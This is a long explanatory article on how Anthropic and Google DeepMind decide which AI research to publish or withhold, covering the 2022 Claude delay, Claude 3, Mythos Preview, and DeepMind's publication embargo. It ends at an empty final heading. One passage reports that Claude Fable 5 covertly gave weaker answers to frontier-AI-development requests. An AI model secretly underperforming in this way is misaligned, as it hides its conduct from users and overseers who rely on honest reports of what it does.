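# Anthropic and Google DeepMind on withholding capabilities research for safety reasons

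## What does Anthropic decline to publish, and why?

Anthropic and Google DeepMind are two of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, founded the company in 2021 with other former employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Anthropic makes the Claude models and, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* (2026), concentrates on business customers. Google DeepMind is Google's AI research division and makes the Gemini models. Google formed it in 2023 by merging its Google Brain team with DeepMind, a London laboratory it had bought in 2014. Both companies publish research papers but keep some of their findings to themselves. Anthropic has given safety as its reason, while Google DeepMind, according to press accounts from 2025, has acted mainly to protect its competitive position.

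Most of the argument concerns capabilities research, work that makes AI systems better at tasks in general, or cheaper to train and run. For example, if a team finds a way to train the same model with half the computing power, its company can train that model for half the price, or spend the old budget on a model that would previously have cost twice as much. Safety research aims to make AI systems behave as intended, and to find out whether they do.

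Once a team publishes a method, a rival's engineers can implement it in their own training code, try it on a small model and, if it works, use it on a large one. They don't have to repeat the failed experiments that came before it. The transformer, the design underneath most language models, spread this way after Google researchers published it in 2017. Scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more computing power and data, are another example. Several of Anthropic's founders worked them out in 2019, while still at OpenAI. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic says these results helped justify training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, and notes that the scaling laws are now available to anyone.

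A company can withhold a research result and still sell the model that came out of it. Claude runs on Anthropic's computers, so customers see its output but not its training method. A company can also keep a finished model unreleased. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic did this with its first Mythos-class models, which it judged too dangerous for the public because they were so good at finding software vulnerabilities. Some models go unreleased for more routine reasons. Anthropic told Axios that it trains many exploratory versions it never intends to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). A company can also rent out a model while keeping its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model on their own machines and retrain it as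 they like.

The motives for withholding research also vary. A company may want to avoid speeding up AI as a whole because it thinks safety research and society need the time. It may fear misuse, for instance by criminals who want to break into computers. Or it may want to stay ahead of its competitors. Fear of misuse is a good reason to withhold a technique for finding security holes, but a much weaker reason to withhold a cheaper way to train models. A company might withhold the cheaper training method to avoid speeding up AI or to keep its lead, and an outsider who sees only that the company hasn't published cannot tell which motive was responsible.

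### The 2023 policy

Anthropic set out its policy in a short passage of *Core views on AI safety*, published on 8 March 2023. It sorts its research into three types. "Capabilities" research aims to make AI systems better at any sort of task, such as writing, image generation or playing games. This includes making language models more efficient and improving the algorithms for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). "Alignment capabilities" research develops new ways of training systems to be helpful, honest and harmless. "Alignment science" examines whether systems really have those qualities and how far the training methods can be trusted. One branch of it is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a neural network is computing from its internal parts. Alignment capabilities and alignment science are both safety research, and Anthropic compares them to a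 blue team that builds and a red team that looks for flaws.

Anthropic writes that it generally does not publish capabilities work, because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It does not mention misuse or competition in that passage. It also does not say that it will publish all its other research, although it describes its motto as "show, don't tell" and says it has focused on releasing a steady stream of safety research.

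The word "generally" leaves room for exceptions, and Anthropic does not say in the document who grants them, how large an improvement must be before it is too large to publish, or whether anyone outside the company can check. The omission is odd because Anthropic says in the same document that it will commit to developing models beyond a certain capability only if it can meet safety standards, and that it will let an independent organisation evaluate its models. An Anthropic researcher who answered readers' questions at the time said that the company treats no research area as safe to publish wholesale, weighs the safety benefit of each release against the risk of acceleration, and puts difficult cases through a formal review. He thought it would be irresponsible to discuss in detail what the company considers safe to publish, which is reasonable, since competitors could use a list of the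 most sensitive topics to decide where to look. Still, outsiders have to take the company's word for this, and they cannot count the papers it decided not to publish.

Anthropic worries about the pace of AI, but it says it does capabilities research because safety research needs frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods also work only on large models. Anthropic gives the example of debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a human can judge the answer more easily. Researchers also need to see how well a method works as models grow, and they will probably need large models to show that such models are very dangerous, if that turns out to be true.

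Building frontier models may hasten the technology Anthropic worries about. The company calls this "a difficult trade-off". It says it must make every effort to keep safety-motivated research from accelerating the deployment of dangerous technologies, but that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers working on systems far behind the frontier.

Keeping capabilities research private eases the trade-off somewhat, because Anthropic can study a stronger model without giving other companies the methods used to build it. But a strong model can still speed up AI development by giving competitors a target and investors a reason to spend, and Anthropic's own progress continues. How much this matters depends on how hard safety turns out to be, and Anthropic said in 2023 that it was very uncertain about that. If existing techniques are nearly good enough, faster progress mostly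 brings the benefits sooner. If the problem is close to insoluble, any acceleration does serious harm, and Anthropic thinks the world should stop developing such models. The company wrote that it should assume it may be in the pessimistic case until it has sufficient evidence otherwise. That assumption supports withholding research, but it also supports building less, a conclusion Anthropic did not draw.

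### RLHF and Constitutional AI

Two methods that Anthropic has published as safety research show how hard it is to separate safety research from capabilities research. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers from a model and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. OpenAI and DeepMind researchers introduced the basic technique in 2017, and Anthropic published its own work on it in 2022. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced later that year, replaces much of the human labour with a written list of principles. The model uses the principles to criticise and rewrite its own answers, and developers train it on the rewritten answers. An AI system then does the comparing that people do in RLHF.

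Both methods turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and mostly declines harmful requests. That makes it safer and also something people will pay for. Anthropic acknowledges that RLHF generates economic value and that people in AI safety often debate whether it "really" was safety research. The company thinks it was. It argues that Constitutional AI and its work on automated testing would have been impossible without RLHF, and that models trained this way are more honest and easier to correct, so they can help with further safety research. It adds that if safety work also makes models more valuable, other developers may invest more in it.

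These arguments show that RLHF was useful for safety, but not that publishing it left the pace of AI unchanged. The argument from incentives even depends on the method making models more valuable. Anthropic sorts research by its purpose, but its reason for withholding research concerns the effect of publishing it, and a method with a safety purpose can still speed up AI progress. For example, Anthropic's 2023 account of why AI progress could become very fast lists Constitutional AI as an early sign of feedback loops in which AI helps with AI research, because the method reduces the company's dependence on human feedback.

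Alignment science has a milder form of the same problem, because capabilities research can draw on published safety research. In 2023 a Stanford group published Hyena, a model design meant to handle much longer texts with less computation, and credited mechanistic interpretability research, including Anthropic's, as an inspiration. One such case doesn't justify keeping interpretability research secret, but it does suggest that decisions about what to publish depend more on the case-by-case weighing the Anthropic researcher described than on the three categories.

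### Statements since 2023

Anthropic appears never to have formally revised the policy. The 2023 text was still on its website, unchanged, after July 2026. Anthropic's more recent statements address related questions, so they are only indirect evidence about this policy.

Anthropic came closest to restating its 2023 position in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5. In the system card, the safety document that accompanies a model, Anthropic disclosed that Fable would covertly give weaker answers when it detected requests about frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic and said, as Goldman reported, that it "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". After a day of angry reactions, the company apologised and made the limits visible, but kept them. Its reasoning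 resembled that of 2023, but concerned particular actors rather than the rate of progress in general.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, thought the episode strengthened the claim that AI safety is a pretext for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was still using its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else, so the frontier would advance anyway and power would become more concentrated. Howard's objection is harder to answer because it holds even if Anthropic's motives are sincere. It also applies to unpublished research, which Anthropic can keep using after deciding that others should not have it.

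A month later, a dispute arose over open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging the US government not to restrict these models. Anthropic did not sign, and Amodei denied wanting to protect his business from competition, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Anthropic then published *Our position on open-weights models*, in which Amodei calls such models a public good as long as they lack dangerous capabilities. He warns that nobody can withdraw weights after release, and asks for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He does not repeat or retract the policy on publishing research.

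Amodei complains of distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. He estimates that it can bring Chinese companies to within a few months of the American frontier. If he is right, withholding papers doesn't protect much of a lead once the leading developer sells access to its model.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) was arguing by the autumn that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on the risks can keep up. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for legislation and described voluntary steps by Anthropic. The principles, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, are risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with employee-like access, a speed limit on AI systems improving themselves, and pacing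 the frontier generally. Publishing research is not one of them. Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", a claim that Lifland (2026) quotes and disputes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

So the aim behind the 2023 policy has become more prominent, but the policy is no longer visible. The commercial reasons for secrecy have also grown. In October 2026 Anthropic published the filing that US law requires before a company sells shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone and expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI systems to do AI research. A company that believes this would keep its training methods secret even if it had no worries about safety.

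### Demonstrations by unreleased models

In the same 2023 passage, Anthropic promised to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities (even without publication)", and pointed to its 2022 decision to use the first Claude for safety research before offering it to the public. A demonstration can speed up competitors even though it doesn't reveal the method, because a team that knows something is possible will search longer for a way to do it and find it easier to raise money.

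On 2 December 2026 Anthropic released a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns linear operators, rules that transform every vector in a space while respecting addition and scaling. In a complex space of finitely many dimensions, every linear operator keeps the vectors of at least one line on that line, though it may stretch or rotate them. For decades mathematicians had asked whether every bounded operator on infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the setting used in quantum physics, similarly maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero vector alone and the whole space. The paper shows that the answer is no by constructing a bounded operator that has no such subspace.

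An internal research model obtained the proof on 14 November, and Anthropic's researchers then confirmed it and worked with Claude on the presentation, according to Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026). Anthropic also released a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Outside reviewers rebuilt that version from its source files, ran it through three separate proof checkers, and confirmed that the formal statement matches the problem (Go Check Yourself, *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem*, 2026).

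The release lets competitors see a capability and study every step of the mathematics, but it does not disclose the data, algorithms or computing power Anthropic used to train the model. In that sense, Anthropic kept to its publication policy.

The proof also gives some idea of how quickly rivals can use each other's published work. It builds partly on a construction from an October OpenAI result on a related, more modest question. According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras, Claude read that construction on 5 November, nine days before the proof was finished. A training method would take longer to absorb, because each trial takes computing time, but it would also spread through publication.

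Earlier, in August, Anthropic (2026) announced that an unreleased research version of Claude had made progress on a question related to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeros of a certain function. The model raised the proven minimum share of zeros that obey the conjecture from 41.6% to 67.2%. In September a team of AI agents running on another internal model wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Anthropic disclosed more about the method. It reported that the agents took a little under two weeks and generated about six billion tokens (word fragments), and it described how they kept plain-language descriptions of each theorem so that they could find and reuse earlier work. Advice on getting more out of an existing model is close to capabilities research, so this may be the sort of exception that the word "generally" allows.

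It is hard to say whether all this counts as "thoughtful", because Anthropic never said what would not count. The 2023 text suggests one defence. Anthropic wrote that it began to deploy Claude once the gap between Claude and the public state of the art had narrowed, and by late 2026 OpenAI was publishing AI mathematics too, so competitors learned less from another such result than they once would have. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time, and solving a famous problem is excellent publicity. The proof is also valuable in itself, and Anthropic could not have published it honestly without revealing what its model can do.

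## Why was Claude held back in 2022, and did that slow the race?

Published accounts disagree about when Anthropic finished training the first Claude. Anthropic says it trained the model in the spring of 2022. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for *TIME*, says the company had just finished training it in the summer of 2022, when Amodei decided not to release it. The profile places that decision about three months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November, which would be around the end of August. Both dates could be right, because a raw language model needs further training to become a usable chatbot. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, about three and a half months after ChatGPT and between six months and a year after training it.

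### The reasons Anthropic gave

In March 2023 Anthropic said it had held Claude back for the sake of safety research until the gap to the public state of the art narrowed. It did not mention a race in that passage, but elsewhere in the document it warned that rapid progress could trigger competitive races and lead companies or nations to deploy untrustworthy systems.

Later accounts give avoiding a race as the main reason for holding Claude back. Perrigo writes that Amodei didn't want to set off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. Amodei said the same in February 2026 on a podcast hosted by the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath. NDTV reported that he had worried a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build the systems safely. Once another company had started the race, he said, Anthropic felt free to release its own model.

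The two reasons are compatible, but the first is weak without the second. A company can sell a model while doing safety research on it, as Anthropic does now. Perhaps a start-up of roughly 50 people could not manage both in 2022. If it could, we need something like the fear of a race to explain why Anthropic didn't.

All these explanations date from after ChatGPT's success, so Amodei could have come up with the race motive in hindsight, but the writer Gwern Branwen's account is some evidence that he didn't. Branwen recalls discussing Anthropic's plans with Amodei in late October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. He came away thinking that the company would build frontier models for safety research but let others release first, to avoid adding to a race. Branwen published this account only much later, but it fits what Anthropic did.

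Perrigo thinks the decision to hold Claude back probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and Amodei told Kamath that the company "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI". "I suspect it was the right thing to do," Amodei told Perrigo. "But it's not totally clear-cut."

Amodei compared his choice to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners each decide whether to betray the other or stay silent. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if they had stayed silent. In Amodei's version the players are AI companies, and the market rewards taking risks and punishes holding back. He said he wanted to change the incentives to remove the dilemma. In 2022 Anthropic held Claude back, while OpenAI released ChatGPT and took the consumer market, roughly as the game predicts. The comparison leaves out what OpenAI knew about Anthropic,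 which turned out to matter.

### How ChatGPT got its launch date

Reuters reported in June 2026 that some OpenAI employees were working on a "super-assistant" in 2022, while co-founder John Schulman was separately building a chat interface. At one point officials considered launching the assistant in March 2023 with GPT-4, OpenAI's next large model. In mid-November 2022 they heard rumours of Anthropic's chatbot. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff to get a chatbot ready as fast as possible, and ChatGPT came out about two weeks later. Reuters attributes this to four people familiar with the matter. The journalist Karen Hao told much the same story in her book *Empire of AI* (2025), though she and Reuters may have spoken to some of the same people.

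Anthropic kept the model unreleased partly to avoid a race, but if the story is right, the model helped to start one. Whether the delay slowed anything depends on what would have happened otherwise, and there are at least two possibilities to compare.

In one alternative, Anthropic releases Claude at the end of August 2022. The boom might then have begun three months earlier. OpenAI could have responded quickly, since it had finished training the models behind ChatGPT early that year, and a real product would presumably have alarmed it more than a rumour did. Amodei seems to have this alternative in mind when he says "probably the world gained a few months".

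But Claude might not have had the effect that ChatGPT had. ChatGPT was free and open to almost anyone, and Anthropic, with 50 people, would have struggled to serve millions of users. When Claude launched in March 2023, Anthropic offered it mainly to businesses that applied for access. A similar launch in August 2022 could have impressed investors and competitors without starting a public craze. In that case, holding Claude back slowed the race by less than three months, and possibly not at all.

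In the other scenario, OpenAI never hears about Claude, either because Anthropic hasn't built it or because nobody reveals it. If OpenAI had then kept to a March 2023 release, ChatGPT would have appeared about three and a half months later. Building Claude may therefore have brought the boom forward by three and a half months. Once Claude existed, holding it back may have kept the boom from starting another three months earlier. Amodei's claim can be true even if the world would have had more time without Anthropic's chatbot.

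I would not put much weight on the exact numbers.

 

OpenAI officials had only considered the March date, and they might have moved it in either direction for other reasons. The sources are anonymous, and Reuters says only that the boom "might not have arrived so quickly" without the rivalry. It is also unclear exactly what OpenAI had heard. The rush seems to have changed ChatGPT's release date more than the pace of research, because GPT-4 still came out in March 2023. The acceleration would have come mostly from the attention and investment that ChatGPT attracted, and nobody knows by how many months that money sped up later progress.

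Amodei's later writing casts doubt on the value of the few months' delay in 2022. In September 2026 he argued that slowing AI down had made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could not act coherently as agents or deceive people in any significant way. He wrote that studying them to learn about the dangers of advanced AI would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. If so, the extra months produced little useful safety research, even though more time to build safely was one of his reasons for the delay.

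The delay could still have been valuable if it pushed back everything that came after it, because the world would then have the extra months now, when there is more to learn from the models. But the full delay may not have lasted, since chips kept improving and investors who arrive later can spend faster.

Amodei certainly values short delays more highly today. In November 2026 he disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he called this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Unlike the 2022 decision, this one postponed building the model, so competitors had no finished chatbot to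 hear about.

### The delay as a costly signal

The delay improved Anthropic's reputation, whatever it did to the pace of AI. Perrigo found that many people in AI safety took it as a sign that the company put safety above money and acclaim. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner developed this idea in *Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 paper for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time.

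The paper is about costly signals, which CSET defines as statements or actions for which the sender pays a price if it backs down or breaks its word. The price can be political, reputational or financial. The idea is that talk about safety is cheap, so an observer learns more from behaviour that a less committed company would find too expensive to copy. The paper describes four kinds:

- Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break.
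- Sunk costs come at the start, such as spending on test facilities.
- Installment costs fall in the future, for example through continuing checks on AI systems.
- Reducible costs also come at the start, but the sender can offset them over time.

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner counted the Claude delay as an installment cost, because Anthropic accepted the loss of future revenue. They thought the delay was meant to encourage better norms in the industry. In their view, by waiting until another company had released a similar product, Anthropic showed it was willing to avoid the corner-cutting that ChatGPT appeared to have spurred. They considered the safety document OpenAI published alongside GPT-4 a less successful signal.

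This reading fits 2023 better than 2022. Restraint can only work as a signal if others know about it, and in 2022 the public did not know that Anthropic was holding anything back. OpenAI apparently learned that Anthropic had a chatbot, but perhaps not that Anthropic meant to hold it back. If Altman feared that Anthropic was about to launch, a credible announcement that it would wait might have calmed him, or he might equally have concluded that he could be first. The announcement would also have revealed the capability that Anthropic was trying not to advertise.

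Holding Claude back was also a smaller sacrifice than it looks in hindsight. Amodei knew that a release could bring fame and money, but nobody knew in August 2022 that a chatbot would become the fastest-growing consumer application in history, so he gave up only a chance at billions. A reputation for caution also helps Anthropic recruit, and Amodei writes that many candidates joined because of some responsible practice. According to Reuters, the company spent about three years catching up with OpenAI and then pulled ahead in late 2025 with its coding tool. In CSET's terms, that looks more like a reducible cost than an installment cost. Still, Anthropic could not count on any of this in 2022, so the delay is decent evidence that its leaders meant what they said at the time.

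Altman objected to the paper, though apparently not to its analysis of Claude. In an email seen by the *New York Times*, he told Toner that it put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company over a data breach. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote, according to Futurism. Fortune (2024), which received no comment from OpenAI, reports that Toner later alleged Altman had lied to other board members to push her off the board. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days, and Toner left. She has since said that the press overstated the paper's role and that the board had lost trust in Altman over several years.

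### Did Anthropic promise not to push the frontier?

The first two generations of Claude were consistent with a policy of letting others go first. Claude 2, for instance, was clearly weaker than GPT-4. But in March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3. According to Perrigo, it was by some measures the most capable AI system then available to the public. Some people in AI safety felt that the company had broken a promise.

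Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, came away from a conversation with Amodei believing that the company was committed to not meaningfully advancing the frontier with a release. Branwen said he got the same impression from his own conversation in October 2022. One person reported that an Anthropic employee had said this understanding was widespread in 2022.

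Another Anthropic employee disputed that. According to him, people at the company used to say they wanted to think carefully about when to release models and to advance capabilities for the sake of safety research, but this was always clearly a strategy, not a commitment. Other employees said staying behind the frontier might have been a priority for a while, but was never an explicit policy. When asked directly, Anthropic said it had no policy against releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art, and that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond it.

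Anthropic has made no known public written promise to hold back models until competitors catch up. The closest is its 2023 remark that it deployed Claude once the gap with publicly available models had narrowed, which describes one decision and does not commit the company to repeating it. Its formal commitment, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, ties the release of more capable models to safety measures but does not require Anthropic to wait for competitors.

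Most likely, Amodei described what he intended to do and his listeners took it as a promise. That is not much of an excuse if he knew how they understood him, since some of them were deciding whether to fund the company, and they can't prove what he said in private. Anthropic could have avoided much of the dispute by announcing in 2024 that it no longer planned to stay behind, and explaining why.

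The post *Anthropic AI made the right call* argues that releasing Claude 3 was right anyway, because competition can reduce investment in AI. If OpenAI alone had the best model, it could charge high prices and investors would expect large profits. When several companies have comparable models, investors can't tell who will win and expect competition to lower returns, so they put less money into the technology. This is possible, but rivalry also gives each company a reason to hurry, as OpenAI apparently did in November 2022.

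By September 2026 Anthropic was "currently winning that AI race", as Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, though probably not by much, since Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei now defends being in the lead because he hopes for a "race to the top", in which other companies copy Anthropic's safety practices. He says this works better for a company that is ahead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field", and adds in a footnote that it still works to some extent for a company that is not. Mowshowitz replies that if Anthropic can improve other companies' practices from second place, he sees much less reason for it to push the frontier as well, particularly because he considers its own safety practices inadequate.

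### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic still holds models back, but it now gives different reasons. In the spring of 2026, it kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public for fear of cyberattacks, although it published a 244-page system card for the model on 7 April. *The Deferral Trap* describes how Anthropic gave selected technology partners access through Project Glasswing, so that defenders could prepare before less responsible actors had similar capabilities.

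Amodei later said that Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February and made them generally available in June, once it had stronger safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. In *I take responsibility*, Constantin (2026) reports that he listed this delay among nine decisions that had cost the company commercially, and estimated that it had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

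The four-month wait was about as long as the one between Amodei's decision in 2022 and the end of that year, but it had a different purpose. In 2022 Anthropic was worried about how competitors would react, and it released Claude after one of them had moved first. In 2026 it waited for its own safeguards because it was worried about what users might do with the model. It also described the model's exceptional abilities in a long public document. That would have defeated the purpose if Anthropic had been trying to avoid a race, since every competitor could learn from the document what was possible. Amodei wrote in June that Mythos Preview had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape".

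The case for waiting was also easier to test than in 2022. Defenders can use a few months to find and fix weaknesses in their software, and those fixes still help after other models catch up. They did not have long. By October, Anthropic was saying that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software vulnerabilities.

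## What changed in Google DeepMind's publication review, and was safety the reason?

Google used to publish even its most valuable AI research. In 2017 eight of its researchers described the transformer in the paper *Attention Is All You Need*. Earlier language models mostly processed text one word at a time. A transformer compares all the words in a passage with each other at once, so engineers can spread the work over many chips and train on far more text. Google used the design in BERT, a language model it added to its search engine in 2019. OpenAI used it for the GPT models and then for ChatGPT, which took Google by surprise, as Márquez and Mora recount in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*.

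### The end of open publication

DeepMind had doubts about openness before ChatGPT came out. In early 2022 it published a study, known as Chinchilla, on how to divide a fixed amount of computing power between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. Developers had been training very large models on too little text. The Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, and learned from more than four times as much text. It performed better than Gopher and took about the same computing power to train. Any developer who read the paper could get a better model for the same money.

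Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and ran it until August 2026, said in Time's *DeepMind's CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He's Urging Caution* (2023) that an internal ethics board had considered whether publishing Chinchilla would be unethical. The concern was that less scrupulous companies might use it to release more powerful systems without proper safeguards. DeepMind published this capabilities research anyway, partly because "we weren't the only people to know". That argument was sensible, because a company achieves little by hiding what its competitors already know.

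In the same interview, Hassabis suggested that DeepMind might soon have to publish less. He complained of "freeloaders", meaning "people who are reading but not contributing to that information base", and said they included nation states, though he declined to tell Time which ones. He may have been thinking of governments that would misuse the research, since he spent much of the interview urging competitors to be careful. But his definition covers anyone who reads without contributing, however responsible they are, and would include Anthropic, given its own publication policy.

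Google's reasons became much clearer in February 2023, when Jeff Dean, who led AI research at Google, told his staff at a meeting to hold off sharing their work with the outside world. He had previously run his department like a university. The *Washington Post* reported the change that May in *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, citing two people who knew about the meeting. Dean said OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers. From then on, Google would publish a paper only after it had turned the work into a product.

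This was a commercial rule, suited to a company that wants to profit from its inventions before anyone copies them. Selling a product doesn't make the method behind it any safer, so a product launch would have been an odd time to start publishing if Dean had been worried about misuse or the pace of AI. Brian Kihoon Lee, a researcher Google had laid off in January, compared the shift to going from peacetime to wartime. In peacetime a company publishes because it gains when the whole field grows, but in wartime, Lee wrote, "it also matters how much your competitors' slice of the pie is growing".

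For people working on language models, the reviews had already become stricter in December 2022, when Google's executives declared a "Code Red" over ChatGPT. One former researcher told the *Post* that approval could take repeated, intense reviews with senior staff. Some researchers left because of the restrictions. Others feared that competitors would publish the same discoveries first, or that Google would use the reviews to block embarrassing papers like a 2020 study of the harms of large language models, which the leaders of Google's Ethical AI team had helped to write. But many employees liked the new policy. Staff watching Dean's announcement on a live stream posted cheerful emoji, hoping the policy would help Google regain its lead.

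Dean's instruction covered Google's own research division. DeepMind was a separate subsidiary of Alphabet, Google's parent company, until April 2023, when it merged with Dean's Brain team under Hassabis. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said the merger would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI" (Alba and Love, 2023). A month earlier, Anthropic had said it withheld capabilities research to avoid accelerating progress across the field as a whole.

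### The Financial Times report

On 1 April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Seven current and former researchers told the newspaper about tougher vetting and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One current researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now." Researchers also needed several approvals before they could publish, according to Investing.com's summary, *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that some papers were never published.

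The six-month embargo looks commercial. It lets Google's engineers use a method before competitors see it, and then makes it available to everyone, including careless companies and hostile governments. A delay could serve safety if DeepMind used the time to prepare safeguards or held the paper until they were ready. But nobody described the embargo that way, and the label "strategic" suggests that DeepMind chose the papers for their value to Google.

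The purpose of the extra approvals depends on what the approvers look for. Three former researchers said DeepMind was reluctant to release papers that could help competitors or that made Gemini look weak beside models such as OpenAI's GPT-4. Holding back a paper because it could help competitors is a commercial decision. Hiding Gemini's weaknesses protects Google's reputation and can work against safety. For example, if a study finds that Gemini gives dangerous answers more often than another model, customers and outside researchers have good reason to want to see it.

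The most puzzling case is a paper that DeepMind reportedly blocked because it revealed vulnerabilities in ChatGPT. According to ITdaily, the concern was that publishing it would look "hostile" to a competitor, which is again about reputation. There might also have been a safety reason, since such a paper could help attackers. But the standard way to limit that risk is to tell the affected company privately and give it time to fix the problem before publishing.

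DeepMind's defence was that it regularly publishes security research under what it calls a responsible disclosure policy, according to the summary *DeepMind Tightens AI Research Publication Controls*. Its record gives this some support. In 2024 researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI and other institutions published a joint paper on extracting hidden information from commercial models, which Urgent Communications covered in *ChatGPT spills secrets in novel PoC attack*. OpenAI's involvement presumably made that paper hard to mistake for an attack on OpenAI. But a company can publish most of its security papers and still block one for a bad reason. If anything, the disclosure policy makes it harder to justify blocking the ChatGPT paper on safety grounds, because DeepMind already had a way to limit the danger.

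Commenting on the policy as a whole, DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing and was updating its rules to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community. This is a strange way to describe an embargo, though it might make sense if clearer rules spared researchers months of work on papers the company would never approve. Investing.com's summary describes DeepMind as balancing its commitment to research against strategic and competitive interests, and doesn't mention safety.

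The *Financial Times* relied largely on people who were unhappy with the rules. One called being unable to publish a "career killer", since researchers depend on their papers to get their next job. A scientist who agreed that her paper was too dangerous to publish would have had less reason to call a journalist, so DeepMind may have withheld some papers for safety reasons without anyone outside hearing of it. But the company could have said so in its reply, and that would have made it look better than the newspaper's explanation did.

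### Nicholas Carlini's account

Four weeks before that report, the well-known security researcher Nicholas Carlini had complained about DeepMind's review process under his own name. Carlini works on adversarial machine learning, finding ways to trick or attack AI systems so that developers can make them safer. He joined Google Brain in 2018 and came to DeepMind through the merger. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) explained why he was leaving for Anthropic.

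Carlini wrote that getting papers approved had become considerably harder over several years. He said he had kept publishing only by forcing his way through, "regardless of what the rules say", though outsiders might think it had been easy. Published papers can therefore make a review process look more permissive than it is. Carlini was the lead author of the 2024 paper on commercial models, so even its publication may reflect his persistence more than DeepMind's openness.

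Carlini disagreed with DeepMind's leaders on two points. He believed that research on security flaws should be open by default, because the field has much to learn in little time. He also wanted scientific papers to read like science, without promotional language or legal hedging. This second complaint suggests that reviewers cared about how papers made Google look, as well as what they revealed. Carlini kept the details of his internal complaints private, so it is impossible to check whether any of DeepMind's objections were reasonable. Some may have been, since his field produces working attacks.

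Still, his account is hard to reconcile with a review process designed mainly for safety. Such a process might delay a paper describing a dangerous attack until developers had fixed the flaw, but it should otherwise make security research easy to publish, because every company needs to know how its models can fail.

Carlini expected Anthropic to be better in this respect. As he understood it, Anthropic does not publish its work on training the best models or designing products, but it does publish safety research because it believes safety "shouldn't be a competitive advantage". The two companies therefore seemed to differ mainly over security research, since both were withholding capabilities research. Carlini's explanation of why Anthropic doesn't publish its training work also differed from the one in its 2023 policy. He wrote that Anthropic doesn't regard that work as research, and did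 not mention a wish to slow AI down.

He was comparing seven years at one company with more than twenty hours of conversations at another that was recruiting him. He admitted that he had received "some special treatment" and did not know whether anyone else would get the same assurances. He advised readers never to trust a company completely, and committed to only a year.

DeepMind kept publishing safety research. In the same week as the *Financial Times* report, it released a long paper on safety methods for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, covered the paper in his newsletter and praised DeepMind for its honesty about the problem (Clark 2025, *Import AI 407*). In September 2026 DeepMind opened the DeepMind Institute, whose first essays include one by Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan on keeping AI systems'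 written reasoning readable so that people can check it for deception. Neither publication was likely to make Gemini look bad or reveal a way to train it, so the commercial rules allowed both.

### Hassabis on misuse and commercial pressure

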